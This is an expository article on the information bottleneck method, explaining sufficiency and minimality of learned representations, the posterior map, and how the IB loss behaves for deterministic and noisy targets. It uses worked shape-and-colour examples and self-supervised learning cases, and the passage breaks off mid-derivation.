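# Minimal sufficient representations under the information bottleneck: what they keep and what they discard

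## Representations, surrogate targets and measures of information

In machine learning, a representation is the description of an input that a model computes on the way to its output. For example, a neural network that classifies photographs turns the pixels of each one into a representation, a list of numbers (2,048 in one common design) from which the last layer computes the class. The information bottleneck is a method for studying representations. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced it in *The information bottleneck method* as a general way to compress a signal while preserving its information about a second variable. The ideal is a minimal sufficient representation, which contains as much information about a chosen target as the full input does and as little other information as possible.

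### Training on one target, using the result for another

Choosing a training target is often difficult because the people who train a network do not know what they will later want from it, or know but cannot afford the labels. *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis, 2018) makes the usual complaint that networks need massive amounts of hand-labelled data, while people can label only a tiny fraction of existing images. Engineers therefore train the network on a surrogate target, a variable that stands in for the later uses. They then remove the top of the network, keep the part that computes the representation (the encoder), and fit a small classifier on top of it with whatever labels they have. The label they want to predict at this later stage is the downstream label.

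Ordinary class labels can serve as the surrogate target. Researchers have long trained networks to name the object in a photograph and then reused the features to detect objects, outline them or write captions. Labeling the photographs still costs money, but it only has to be done once for all of these tasks.

Gidaris and colleagues rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to predict the rotation, a target that requires no human labelling. They expected that a network could not tell which way up a dog is without detecting features such as its head and legs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained the first two blocks of a network to predict rotation, froze those blocks' weights, and trained only the third block on the class labels. The network reached 91.16% accuracy, against 92.80% when the same network was trained on class labels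 throughout and 72.50% when the frozen blocks had random weights.

In the same experiments, a classifier that used the output of the second block of a five-block network got 89.76% of the objects right, and one that used the output of the fifth got 50.37%. Gidaris and colleagues supposed that the later blocks had become more and more specific to rotation. That is a guess about the cause, but a theory of representations ought to explain such a large drop.

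Another target that needs no labels is a second view of the same image. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) made two altered copies of every photograph by random cropping, colour distortion and blur. They trained a network to match each copy with its partner among all the copies in the training batch. At the default batch size, 8,190 of the other copies came from different photographs. After training, they discarded the last few layers and kept the encoder. A linear classifier trained on the encoder's frozen representation reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand classes, matching a standard network trained on the labels.

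This way of working has since become routine. *DINOv3* (2025) trains a vision model without labels, keeps it frozen for use on many tasks, and reports that it outperforms networks pretrained with labels on demanding tasks. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) takes its features from a smaller version, distilled from a network trained on roughly 1.7 billion web images, and fits only a logistic regression to them. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) freezes each pretrained model, discards the parts specific to its training target, and trains a light head for each of three tasks, classification, segmentation and depth estimation. In all these cases, the quality of the result depends on what information the representation retains after training on the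 surrogate target.

### Entropy and mutual information

To say what a representation keeps, one needs a measure of "how much". Information theory supplies it, at the price of ignoring importance: Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, makes the point that only the probabilities of events count, however much or little the events matter to anyone. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rare events carry more. The entropy of a variable X is the average of this over its values:

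H(X) = Σₓ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about X before seeing it. A variable with n equally likely values has entropy log₂ n, the maximum for n values. Four equally likely values give 2 bits, but probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 give only 1.75 bits, because guessing the most common value is right half the time.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about one variable that remains, on average, after one has seen another:

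H(Y|X) = Σₓ p(x) H(Y|X=x)

When the target Y is the rotation applied to an image, the uncertainty H(Y|X=x) depends on the image. It is about 0 for a photograph of a dog, because the rotation is clear from the image. For a photograph of a plain ball, all four rotations may look alike, leaving up to 2 bits of uncertainty. H(Y|X) is the average of H(Y|X=x) over all images.

Mutual information is the drop from one entropy to the other, the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

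I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Mutual information is symmetric, since it also equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Applying a reversible transformation to a representation doesn't change its mutual information with any other variable, even though a simple classifier may no longer be able to use that information.

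The conditional version asks the same question of someone who already knows a third variable C:

I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C)

This is also never negative, because it is an average of ordinary mutual informations, one for each value of C. It can be smaller or larger than I(A;B).

The chain rule splits the information that two variables give jointly into a part from one and an additional part from the other:

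I(A,B;C) = I(B;C) + I(A;C|B)

It holds because the right-hand side is [H(C) − H(C|B)] + [H(C|B) − H(C|A,B)], and the middle terms cancel.

### Depending on the world only through the input

A representation Z is something that one computes from X. The computation may be a fixed function, or it may involve chance, as when a network adds random noise to its own activations. What matters is where the chance comes from. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, give the condition in exact form: once one knows X, Z is independent of every other variable in the system. For the target this means

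I(Z;Y|X) = 0

and the same holds for any downstream label. Information theorists write the situation as a Markov chain, Y – X – Z.

Suppose the photographs sit in folders named after their classes, and the encoder reads the folder name along with the pixels. If X is only the pixels, the condition fails, because the folder name gives Z information about the class that does not come through X. Including the folder name in X fixes this. Tishby and colleagues add that the condition is not a modelling assumption about the data. It follows from how the encoder constructs Z, and it does not guarantee that Z contains as much information about Y as X does.

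The data processing inequality draws the consequence:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing the input cannot add information about the target. By the chain rule, I(X,Z;Y) equals both I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X) and I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z). The term I(Z;Y|X) is zero, so I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z). Since I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y). The difference, I(X;Y|Z), is the number of bits about the target that the representation loses. A representation is sufficient when this loss is zero.

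The same trick, this time with I(X,Y;Z), splits what the representation stores about the input:

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

Federici and colleagues call I(Z;Y) the predictive information and I(X;Z|Y) the superfluous information. The latter is superfluous only with respect to Y. For example, information that is superfluous for predicting rotation may later be needed to identify species.

### Shapes and colours

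As an example, let each input be a pair X = (shape, colour). The shape is a circle, square, triangle or star, and the colour is red, yellow, green or blue. Shape and colour are independent and uniformly distributed, so all sixteen inputs are equally likely and H(X) = log₂ 16 = 4 bits, 2 for the shape and 2 for the colour.

Let the surrogate target Y be the shape, so H(Y) = 2 bits. The input determines the shape, so H(Y|X) = 0 and I(X;Y) = 2 bits. The colour remains completely uncertain when the shape is known, so H(X|Y) = 2 bits. Let the downstream label Y′ be the colour. Again I(X;Y′) = 2 bits, but I(Y;Y′) = 0 because shape and colour are independent. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) uses a set-up of the same form for its theorem on surrogate tasks, in which the input has two independent parts and the target depends on one of them.

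By the data processing inequality, no representation can carry more than 2 bits about the shape or more than 2 bits about the colour, but the amounts can vary widely below these limits. The table gives, in bits, how much information several representations store about the input, how much of it is predictive and how much superfluous for the shape, and how much information they carry about the colour.

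| Representation Z | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y), shape | I(X;Z\|Y), superfluous | I(Z;Y′), colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same symbol for every input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole input | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The shape | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The colour | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The shape, and whether the colour is warm (red, yellow) or cool | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The shape on half of occasions, by a coin flip, and a blank otherwise | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
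| Shape number plus colour number, modulo 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In every row the second and third figures add up to the first, as the split requires. The representation in the coin-flip row has its own randomness. When the blank appears, all 2 bits about the shape remain unknown, and when the shape appears none do, so on average 1 bit remains unknown and the representation supplies the other. The coin must be independent of the shape and the colour. If it came up heads more often for circles, a blank would give some information about the shape, and the calculation would change.

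In the last row, the shapes and the colours are each numbered 0 to 3, and Z is the remainder when the sum of the two numbers is divided by 4. Every remainder is equally likely whatever the shape, and equally likely whatever the colour, so Z gives no information about either by itself. Yet Z contains 2 bits of information about the input. Anyone who also knows the shape can subtract its number modulo 4 and recover the colour exactly, so conditioning on the shape raises the information about colour from I(Z;Y′) = 0 to its maximum, I(Z;Y′|Y) = 2 bits. The size of I(X;Z) therefore does not determine which labels can be predicted from Z, and superfluous bits need not be useful for any particular later task.

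The representations in three rows carry the full 2 bits about the shape: the whole input, the shape alone, and the shape with warm or cool. Training only for good predictions of shape would not favour any of them over the others, but they differ in how well they predict the colour. The whole input predicts it perfectly, the shape with warm or cool gives one bit about it, and the shape alone leaves only blind guessing.

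### Where the information bottleneck comes from

Tishby and colleagues started from a gap in rate distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression. The theory requires the user to specify in advance how bad each possible error is, and this measure of error determines which features are kept. A recording of speech takes up orders of magnitude more bits than a transcript, so one can compress the sound enormously without losing any words, but nobody knows the right measure of error for speech. They pointed out that an arbitrary measure amounts to an arbitrary choice of features.

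Their way out was to let a second variable define relevance. If the aim is to recognise speech, the transcript is that variable; if the aim is to identify speakers, it is the speaker's identity. One then looks for the rule p(z|x), which may be random, that minimises

L = I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

The first term penalizes each bit stored about the input, and the second rewards bits about the relevant variable. β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first, so a larger β keeps more information. At β = 0, sending every input to the same symbol minimizes the objective. The formulation assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y is known and does not address how to estimate it from samples.

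The speech example shows why reusing a representation can be difficult. A code that is ideal for the transcript may have dropped the speaker's voice, and the person who compressed the recordings may not have known that anyone would want to identify the speaker. In learning without labels, the surrogate target replaces the relevant variable, and Yang and colleagues write the loss in this form. This form is an idealisation, because the loss that Chen and colleagues minimised has no explicit penalty on I(X;Z). Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training compresses as if it did.

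Suppose a network learns to predict Y under a loss that also penalizes every bit its representation stores about X. Which bits does the representation keep, and which must it discard? How well can any classifier later predict a different label Y′ from what remains?

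## Sufficient and minimal sufficient representations

In the example of shapes and colours, three representations are sufficient because they carry all 2 bits about the shape. Of these, only the shape itself is minimal, since it stores nothing else. Both terms need exact definitions, because minimality has a consequence for noisy targets that does not appear in the example, where the target is deterministic.

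### Sufficiency

Recall that a representation Z is sufficient for the target Y when it loses none of the input's information about Y:

I(X;Y|Z) = 0

Since I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z) for any Z that depends on the world only through X, this is the same as an equality of two totals:

I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)

The argument covers random representations as well as fixed functions, and *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) states the result for both. It requires I(Z;Y|X) = 0. Without this condition, an encoder that also reads the folder name could reach I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y) by using information from the folder while losing some of the information about Y in the pixels.

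A third form of the condition looks at individual inputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

D(p‖q) = Σᵧ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y))

It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. Once X is known, Z says nothing further about Y, so I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X). Writing out both entropies as averages over pairs (x, z) gives

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(x,z) D(p(Y|x)‖p(Y|z))

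*Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (Domb, 2026) uses this identity to treat the information bottleneck as a lossy compression problem, with the divergence as the measure of error. Z is sufficient when the average divergence is zero. Because the divergence is never negative, this happens exactly when p(Y|z) = p(Y|x) for every input x and every value z that x can produce.

Sufficiency is much older than information theory. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, proposed it as a criterion for judging a statistic, which is any quantity computed from a sample. There X is the sample and Y is an unknown parameter of the process that produced it. If a coin of unknown bias is tossed three times and gives two heads, the sequence was HHT, HTH or THH, each with probability 1/3 whatever the bias. Once the number of heads is known, the order of the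 tosses is no further evidence about the bias, so the number of heads is sufficient. Fisher's parameter need not have a probability distribution, but mutual information requires one. For a target that has a distribution, such as a class label, Fisher's condition that X does not depend on Y given the statistic Z is the same as I(X;Y|Z) = 0.

### Two definitions of minimality

The whole input is sufficient for every target, since Z = X leaves nothing more to learn from X. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019), in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, object that copying the whole signal hardly counts as extracting what is relevant. More generally, adding information about the input to a sufficient representation leaves it sufficient, so a further condition is needed to exclude unneeded information.

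The classical definition goes back to Lehmann and Scheffé's *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation* (1950). A sufficient Z is minimal if, for every sufficient S, there is a function f with Z = f(S), except perhaps on events of probability zero. In the example, the shape is a function of the whole input, and also of the shape together with warm or cool, but neither of these is a function of the shape alone. A representation without randomness groups the inputs by the value it assigns them, and the classical definition selects the coarsest grouping that loses no information about the target. The whole input makes sixteen groups of one, the shape together with warm or cool makes eight groups of two, and the shape alone makes four groups of four.

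Under the informational definition, which is the usual one in machine learning, a sufficient Z is minimal if no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(X;Z). The three candidates store 4, 3 and 2 bits about X, so the shape is again the minimal one.

Yang and colleagues state the classical definition but minimise a loss that contains I(X;Z), which follows the informational one. It is not obvious that this switch is valid, because the classical definition doesn't mention bits. Nor does that definition guarantee that any sufficient statistic is a function of all the others. The posterior map shows that such a statistic exists and that the switch is valid.

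### The posterior map

The posterior map T* sends each input x to the distribution of the target given that input:

T*(x) = p(Y|x)

Two inputs have the same value of T* when the target has the same probability distribution given either input. If the target is which of four rotations was applied to a photograph, all photographs that have clearly been turned by 90 degrees fall into one group, whether they show dogs or cars. Photographs of a plain ball form another group, because each rotation has probability 1/4. Below, T* also stands for the random variable T*(X), the group to which a randomly drawn input belongs.

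T* is sufficient. Every input in group t gives Y the distribution t, so the average over the group is also t, and p(Y|T* = t) = t. Knowing the group therefore leaves as much uncertainty about Y as knowing the input does, so H(Y|T*) = H(Y|X). Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives I(T*;Y) = I(X;Y).

T* is a function of every sufficient representation Z, including random ones, which is the classical sense of minimality. If Z is sufficient, then p(Y|z) = p(Y|x) whenever x can produce z, so z alone determines p(Y|x), which is T*(x).

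No sufficient Z stores fewer bits than T*. Since Z determines T*, adding T* to Z adds no information, and the chain rule gives

I(X;Z) = I(X;T*) + I(X;Z|T*) = H(T*) + I(X;Z|T*)

The second step holds because the input determines its group, so H(T*|X) = 0 and I(X;T*) = H(T*). Since conditional mutual information is never negative, I(X;Z) ≥ H(T*), with equality exactly when I(X;Z|T*) = 0. T* is therefore minimal in the informational sense too. Domb presents these steps as a consolidation of classical facts.

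I(X;Z|T*) is the number of bits Z uses to distinguish inputs within the same group. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, gives a small example. The input is 1 + d independent fair bits, and the target is a noisy copy of the first bit. T* has two groups and needs 1 bit. A representation that copies the whole input stores 1 + d bits, d more than T*, and predicts the target no better.

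Armstrong also proves that one can always remove this excess. In effect, one replaces each input, before encoding it, with one drawn at random from the same group, in proportion to how common each member is. This leaves I(Z;Y) unchanged and lowers I(X;Z) by exactly I(X;Z|T*), even if Z was not sufficient. In the example that stores shape plus warm or cool, the warm/cool marker becomes random and unrelated to the actual colour, and the stored information falls from 3 bits to 2.

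The bit counts above assume finitely many groups. Suppose instead that X is uniform between 0 and 1, with p(Y=1|x) = x. No two inputs share a posterior, so T* has to keep x exactly, which takes infinitely many bits. Every sufficient Z determines T*, so I(X;Z) is always infinite and the informational definition cannot rank sufficient representations. Domb suggests substituting differential entropy, the analogue of entropy for continuous variables, but the formula I(X;T*) = H(T*) still fails because the differential entropy of T* given X is minus infinity instead of zero. The classical definition still works because, as Armstrong notes, every sufficient statistic determines the posterior in this more general setting too.

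### Random encoders

For representations that are fixed functions of a discrete input, the two definitions of minimality agree. He, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WaterVIB*, a paper on hiding robust watermarks in images, prove this in both directions. If Z is minimal in the classical sense, it is a function of any sufficient S, and the data processing inequality gives I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;S). For the converse, suppose that Z stores the least possible, so that I(X;Z|T*) = 0. By definition

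I(X;Z|T*) = H(Z|T*) − H(Z|X,T*)

The last term is zero because X determines Z. So H(Z|T*) is also zero, which means T* determines Z. Since Z also determines T*, they differ only in how their values are labeled. *Dependence Induced Representations* (2024) notes that classical minimal sufficient statistics are likewise all informationally equivalent, so one may speak of "the" minimal sufficient statistic.

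The two definitions are no longer equivalent when the encoder is random. Let Z be the shape together with the result of a fair coin toss. The toss is independent of the input, so I(X;Z) is still 2 bits and Z is minimal in the informational sense. But Z is not minimal in the classical sense, because no function of the shape can reproduce the toss. No random encoder can meet the classical definition, since Z would then have to be a function of T* and therefore of the input. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* that the classical definition is not really meaningful for random representations.

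The difference does not matter for later use. If I(X;Z|T*) = 0, an input influences Z only through its group, and the rest of Z is noise. Any downstream label Y′ depends on Z only through the input, so I(Z;Y′|T*) is also zero. Since Z determines T*, the chain rule gives I(Z;Y′) = I(T*;Y′). Every informationally minimal representation therefore carries the same number of bits about any later label as T* does.

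### Predictive and superfluous information

The information that a representation Z contains about the input X is the sum of a predictive part and a superfluous part, I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y), where Y is the target. If Z is sufficient, the predictive part equals I(X;Y), so only the superfluous part can vary. Federici and colleagues conclude that a sufficient representation contains the least information about the input when I(X;Z|Y) is as small as possible.

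The smallest possible value need not be zero. A minimal sufficient Z stores H(T*) bits, of which I(X;Y) are predictive, so what remains is

I(X;Z|Y) = H(T*) − I(X;Y) = H(T*|Y)

The second equality holds because I(T*;Y) = I(X;Y). The superfluous part is the uncertainty about the group that remains once the label is known.

With a deterministic target there is no such uncertainty. Each posterior puts probability 1 on a single label, so there is one group for each label, and

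I(X;Z) = H(T*) = H(Y) = I(X;Y)

A minimal sufficient representation is then a one-to-one recoding of the label. This is why the shape contained 2 bits, all of them predictive of the label.

Now take a noisy binary target. Let p(Y=1|x) be 0.1 for a quarter of the inputs, 0.5 for half of them and 0.9 for the remaining quarter. T* takes three values with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so

H(T*) = ¼·2 + ½·1 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits

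Overall the two labels are equally likely and H(Y) = 1 bit. An input with posterior 0.1 or 0.9 leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about its label, and an input with posterior 0.5 leaves a full bit. Therefore

H(Y|X) = ½·0.469 + ½·1 ≈ 0.73 bits

I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.73 ≈ 0.27 bits

The minimal sufficient representation stores 1.5 bits about the input, of which only 0.27 are predictive and the other 1.23 are superfluous. The superfluous part is the entropy of the representation given Y. When Y = 1, the three groups have probabilities 0.05, 0.5 and 0.45, so the entropy is 1.23 bits. By symmetry, it is the same when Y = 0.

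Most of the surplus, 1 bit, records whether the input was a clear case or a toss-up, and so how confident a prediction should be. Whether an input is a toss-up is independent of the label, since half of the inputs are toss-ups for either label. The representation must still keep this information, because a good predictor has to treat clear cases and toss-ups differently.

Storing only the more likely label would take fewer bits but lose information about Y. Armstrong notes that a hard predicted label is sufficient only when all inputs with the same predicted label share the same posterior. In this example, predicting 1 whenever the probability is at least 0.5 merges the toss-ups with the clear cases of 1. The merged group has an average posterior of 0.63, and the predicted label carries about 0.17 bits about Y instead of 0.27.

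Noise in the target does not always produce a surplus. Suppose a fair coin flip assigns label 1 or 2 to each input in one half, and label 3 or 4 to each input in the other half. The target is noisy, with H(Y|X) = 1 bit, but the label always determines the group, so H(T*|Y) = 0. According to Domb, the surplus is zero whenever different groups never produce the same label.

Domb also argues that the surplus is small when the target is nearly deterministic, which is right if the nearly certain inputs share a few posteriors but can fail badly otherwise. Take 1,024 equally likely inputs, half in each of two classes, and give each input a slightly different chance of a wrong label, always below 1%. The posteriors are all different, so T* must distinguish all the inputs and H(T*) = 10 bits. I(X;Y) is between 0.9 and 1 bit, so about 9 bits are superfluous. If the labels were exactly deterministic,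 T* would need only 1 bit. Exact sufficiency is thus very sensitive to small differences in probability, even those too small to detect from a realistic number of labels.

The table gives values in bits for these cases, for two small examples from Domb (one where the labels are certain and one where the posteriors are 0.1 and 0.9), and for a version of the rotation task. The labels are equally likely overall in every row.

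| Target | Stored by a minimal sufficient Z | Predictive, I(X;Y) | Superfluous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, every label certain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| p(Y=1\|x) is 0.1 or 0.9, equally often | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| p(Y=1\|x) is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 1.23 |
| Label 1 or 2 for half of the inputs, 3 or 4 for the rest, by coin flip | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotation, when half of the photographs show a plain ball | 2 | 1 | 1 |
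| 1,024 inputs, each with its own error rate below 1% | 10 | above 0.9 | about 9 |
| p(Y=1\|x) = x, with x uniform between 0 and 1 | infinite | 0.28 | infinite |

In the rotation row, the superfluous bit is whether the photograph shows a ball. A network needs this bit to predict rotation as well as possible, because it must give all four answers equal probability for a ball.

### Low-dimensional, disentangled, easy to read out

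Minimality limits only how much information a representation contains about the input. The definition does not guarantee other desirable properties, though they are easy to assume.

A low-dimensional representation is not necessarily minimal. If Z numbers the sixteen coloured shapes from 0 to 15, it has a single coordinate but stores all 4 bits, so it is not minimal for the shape. A list of four coordinates, with a 1 in the shape's position and 0 elsewhere, stores 2 bits and is minimal. Domb distinguishes dimension from entropy for T* itself. For a target with K values, T* is a list of K probabilities that sum to 1, so K − 1 numbers are enough to specify it, but its entropy can be large even when K is small. With the 1,024 inputs above, T* is one number with 10 bits of entropy.

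A representation is disentangled when separate coordinates correspond to separate factors behind the input, such as shape and colour. Suppose the target is the pair of shape and colour, so that a minimal sufficient representation must keep the whole input. The pair (shape, colour) does this in disentangled form. Another pair, made of the shape number and the sum of the shape and colour numbers modulo 4, also keeps the whole input, since subtraction recovers the colour. This second pair mixes the two factors in one coordinate, but it stores the same 4 bits and is just as minimal. As Domb notes, any reversible rescrambling of an optimal representation is also optimal, so a loss made only of mutual informations has the same value for both pairs.

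Rescrambling can also prevent a simple classifier from extracting the information, as Dubois and colleagues stress. For the target with posteriors 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, Z can be a single number, 0, 1 or 2, that identifies the group. If the numbers follow the order of the posteriors, a logistic regression on Z reproduces all three probabilities exactly. If 0 stands for 0.1, 1 for 0.9 and 2 for 0.5, Z is equally minimal, but the output of a logistic regression can only rise or only fall as Z increases, so the best one extracts about 0.04 of the 0.27 bits.

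## What the information bottleneck penalty produces

A minimal sufficient representation stores the fewest bits of any sufficient representation. The information bottleneck loss, L = I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y), instead trades stored bits against information about the target. Discarding one bit about the target lowers the loss if it saves more than β stored bits. Whether the Z that minimizes the loss is still sufficient depends on β and on how noisy the target is.

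### The trade-off and the information curve

Let F(r) be the most information about Y that a representation Z can carry while storing at most r bits about X. The graph of F is the information curve. F(r) never exceeds I(X;Y). It also never exceeds r, because all of Z's information about Y comes through X, so I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z).

The curve is also concave, so each additional stored bit adds at most as much information about the target as the one before. Suppose a coin toss independent of the input chooses between two encoders, and Z records which one was used. Both I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) are then averages of the two encoders' values, weighted by the coin's probabilities. Varying these probabilities achieves every point on the line segment between two achievable points.

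Minimising L means minimising r − βF(r). Where F is smooth, the minimum lies where the slope of F is 1/β. At β = 2, the best representation is at the point where storing more information would add only half a bit about the target per extra bit stored.

Many papers put β on I(X;Z) instead of I(Z;Y). Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, maximise I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z), so a large β means strong compression, and they warn about the difference in a footnote. Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, use both conventions, one for the background and one for their own loss. Below, λ is a weight on I(X;Z), equal to 1/β when β is the weight on I(Z;Y).

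*On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) notes that an empty representation is optimal for β up to 1 whatever the target, because L ≥ (1 − β)I(X;Z) ≥ 0. The same paper gives Z = X as an optimal encoder in the limit of infinite β, and Tishby and colleagues describe a push toward arbitrarily detailed codes. This holds only if the penalty on I(X;Z) vanishes altogether. At any finite β the penalty remains, and Armstrong's averaging within groups of inputs that share a posterior p(Y|x) lowers I(X;Z) without changing I(Z;Y). Every minimiser therefore treats inputs in the same group alike, and raising β restores only distinctions between groups.

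### Deterministic targets

When the input fixes the target, I(X;Y) = H(Y), and a short argument settles every value of β. From I(X;Z) ≥ I(Z;Y),

L ≥ (1 − β)I(Z;Y)

If β is below 1, the right-hand side is at least zero, so L is too, and the empty representation has L = 0. Any Z with L = 0 must have I(Z;Y) = 0, and then I(X;Z) = 0 as well, so only empty representations are optimal.

Suppose β is above 1. Now 1 − β is negative, and since I(Z;Y) cannot exceed H(Y),

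L ≥ (1 − β)H(Y)

Z = Y reaches this bound. Any other Z reaches it only if both inequalities are equalities: I(Z;Y) = H(Y), which means Z is sufficient, and I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y), which means Z contains no superfluous information. The minimisers are therefore exactly the minimal sufficient representations, whether β is 1.01 or 1,000.

At β = 1 the loss is I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z|Y), so every Z without superfluous information has the minimum loss of zero. In the example of shapes and colours, these include the empty representation, the shape, and a representation that shows the shape with probability 1/2. At β = 1.01 their losses are 0, −0.02 and −0.01, and at β = 0.99 they are 0, 0.02 and 0.01. As β rises past 1, the optimum therefore jumps from the empty representation to the full shape.

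Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) show in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* that the information curve for a deterministic target has two straight pieces, a diagonal up to the corner where I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) both equal H(Y), and a flat line beyond it. Varying β cannot trace this curve, because every β above 1 gives the corner. To reach points on the diagonal below the corner, they propose an objective with a squared penalty, I(Z;Y) − λI(X;Z)². On the diagonal, where both quantities equal r, this is r − λr², which has a single maximum at r = 1/(2λ). For the shapes, λ = 0.5 gives a representation with 1 bit and λ = 0.25 gives one with the full 2 bits.

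Their second caveat is that every point on the diagonal has a trivial solution, which is to copy the label with some probability and otherwise emit a blank. A compressed code for photographs that merges border collies with golden retrievers before merging them with teapots would be better, but the loss does not favor it over the trivial solution.

The third caveat applies to deep networks that classify every training input correctly. Every layer of such a network carries the full H(Y) of information about the label, so later layers can store less about the input than earlier ones, but no less about the label.

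To test the first two caveats, Kolchinsky and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a noisy two-unit layer as Z. Varying the strength of the ordinary penalty produced three kinds of solution. With no penalty, Z stored about 11.5 bits. The second kind had a compact cluster for each digit (3.3 bits), and the third was a total collapse. The collapse came at λ ≈ 0.45, or β ≈ 2.2, whereas the theoretical value is β = 1. They attribute the gap to practical details of the optimisation. The squared penalty gave ten clusters, then six, three and one as λ grew. In one run the three clusters were the 1s, the 7s and all the other digits, but other runs grouped the digits differently.

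These results hold approximately when the target is slightly noisy. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that if the target is within ε of deterministic, every optimum of L lies within about ε log(1/ε) of the corner. The optimum is therefore much less sensitive than exact sufficiency to tiny differences in probability. In the example of 1,024 inputs in two classes, suppose each input has its own error rate, with the rates spread evenly between 0 and 1%. T* stores 10 bits, while naming only the class stores 1 bit and loses about 0.0014 bits about the label. Storing the nine extra bits does not improve L until β exceeds roughly 6,400. So when the target is nearly deterministic, a moderate penalty yields a representation close to the label itself and far smaller than the exactly sufficient one.

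### Noisy targets and soft assignments

For a general target, Tishby and colleagues derived a condition that every optimal encoder satisfies:

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β D(p(Y|x)‖p(Y|z)))

The divergence D is in natural units here (with bits, 2 replaces e). The condition comes from asking what happens to L when an input x moves a little of its probability from one value of z to another. The effect of adding probability at z is proportional to

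log[p(z|x)/p(z)] − β Σᵧ p(y|x) log[p(y|z)/p(y)]

At a minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to p(z|x) must be the same for every z that x uses, because otherwise shifting probability from one z to another would lower the loss. Solving for p(z|x), and absorbing everything that depends on x alone into the normalisation, gives the equation for the encoder. The divergence between the posteriors p(y|x) and p(y|z) appears in it as the measure of error, which rate distortion theory would have required us to choose in advance.

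The right-hand side contains p(z) and p(y|z), which depend on the encoder, so the equation defines the encoder only implicitly. One can compute p(z) and p(y|z) from the current encoder, update the encoder, and repeat. Every optimal encoder satisfies the equation, but *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) points out that some of its solutions are not optimal. The empty representation always satisfies it, because p(y|z) is then the same for every z.

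Two inputs with the same posterior get the same assignment. Between inputs with different posteriors, the assignment is soft. If every label has nonzero probability for every input, all the divergences are finite, so the exponential is never zero and every input can produce every value of z in use. But sufficiency requires p(Y|z) = p(Y|x) for every z that x can produce. Both conditions can hold only if all inputs share one posterior, which means the input has no information about the target. In every other case under this assumption, the optimal representation at any finite β loses some information about the target.

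The loss shrinks as β grows. An optimal Z does at least as well as T*, and rearranging L(Z) ≤ L(T*) gives

I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y) ≤ H(T*)/β

With finitely many groups, a representation generally becomes exactly sufficient only in the limit as β goes to infinity. Deterministic targets are an exception because each group gives the other groups' labels probability zero, so the divergence is infinite and the assignment becomes hard at finite β. The same is true of a noisy target whose groups never share a label, like the earlier one with labels 1 or 2 for half of the inputs and 3 or 4 for the rest. The assignment stays soft at finite β when the groups' labels overlap.

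### A fair bit with a noisy label

Let X be a fair bit and let Y be X flipped with probability 0.1. Then X carries I(X;Y) = 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits of information about Y, where h(p) is the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability p. The minimal sufficient representation T* is X itself and stores 1 bit.

Suppose that seeing z makes the probability of X = 1 equal to (1 + u)/2. The label noise then makes the probability of Y = 1 equal to (1 + 0.8u)/2. Write g(u) = 1 − h((1 + u)/2) for the information that such a z gives about X, so that I(X;Z) is the average of g(u) over z, and I(Z;Y) the average of g(0.8u). The function has the expansion

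g(u) = (1/ln 2)(u²/2 + u⁴/12 + u⁶/30 + …)

Replacing u by 0.8u multiplies the first term by 0.64 and the later ones by less. So I(Z;Y) ≤ 0.64 I(X;Z) for every possible encoder, and

L ≥ (1 − 0.64β)I(X;Z)

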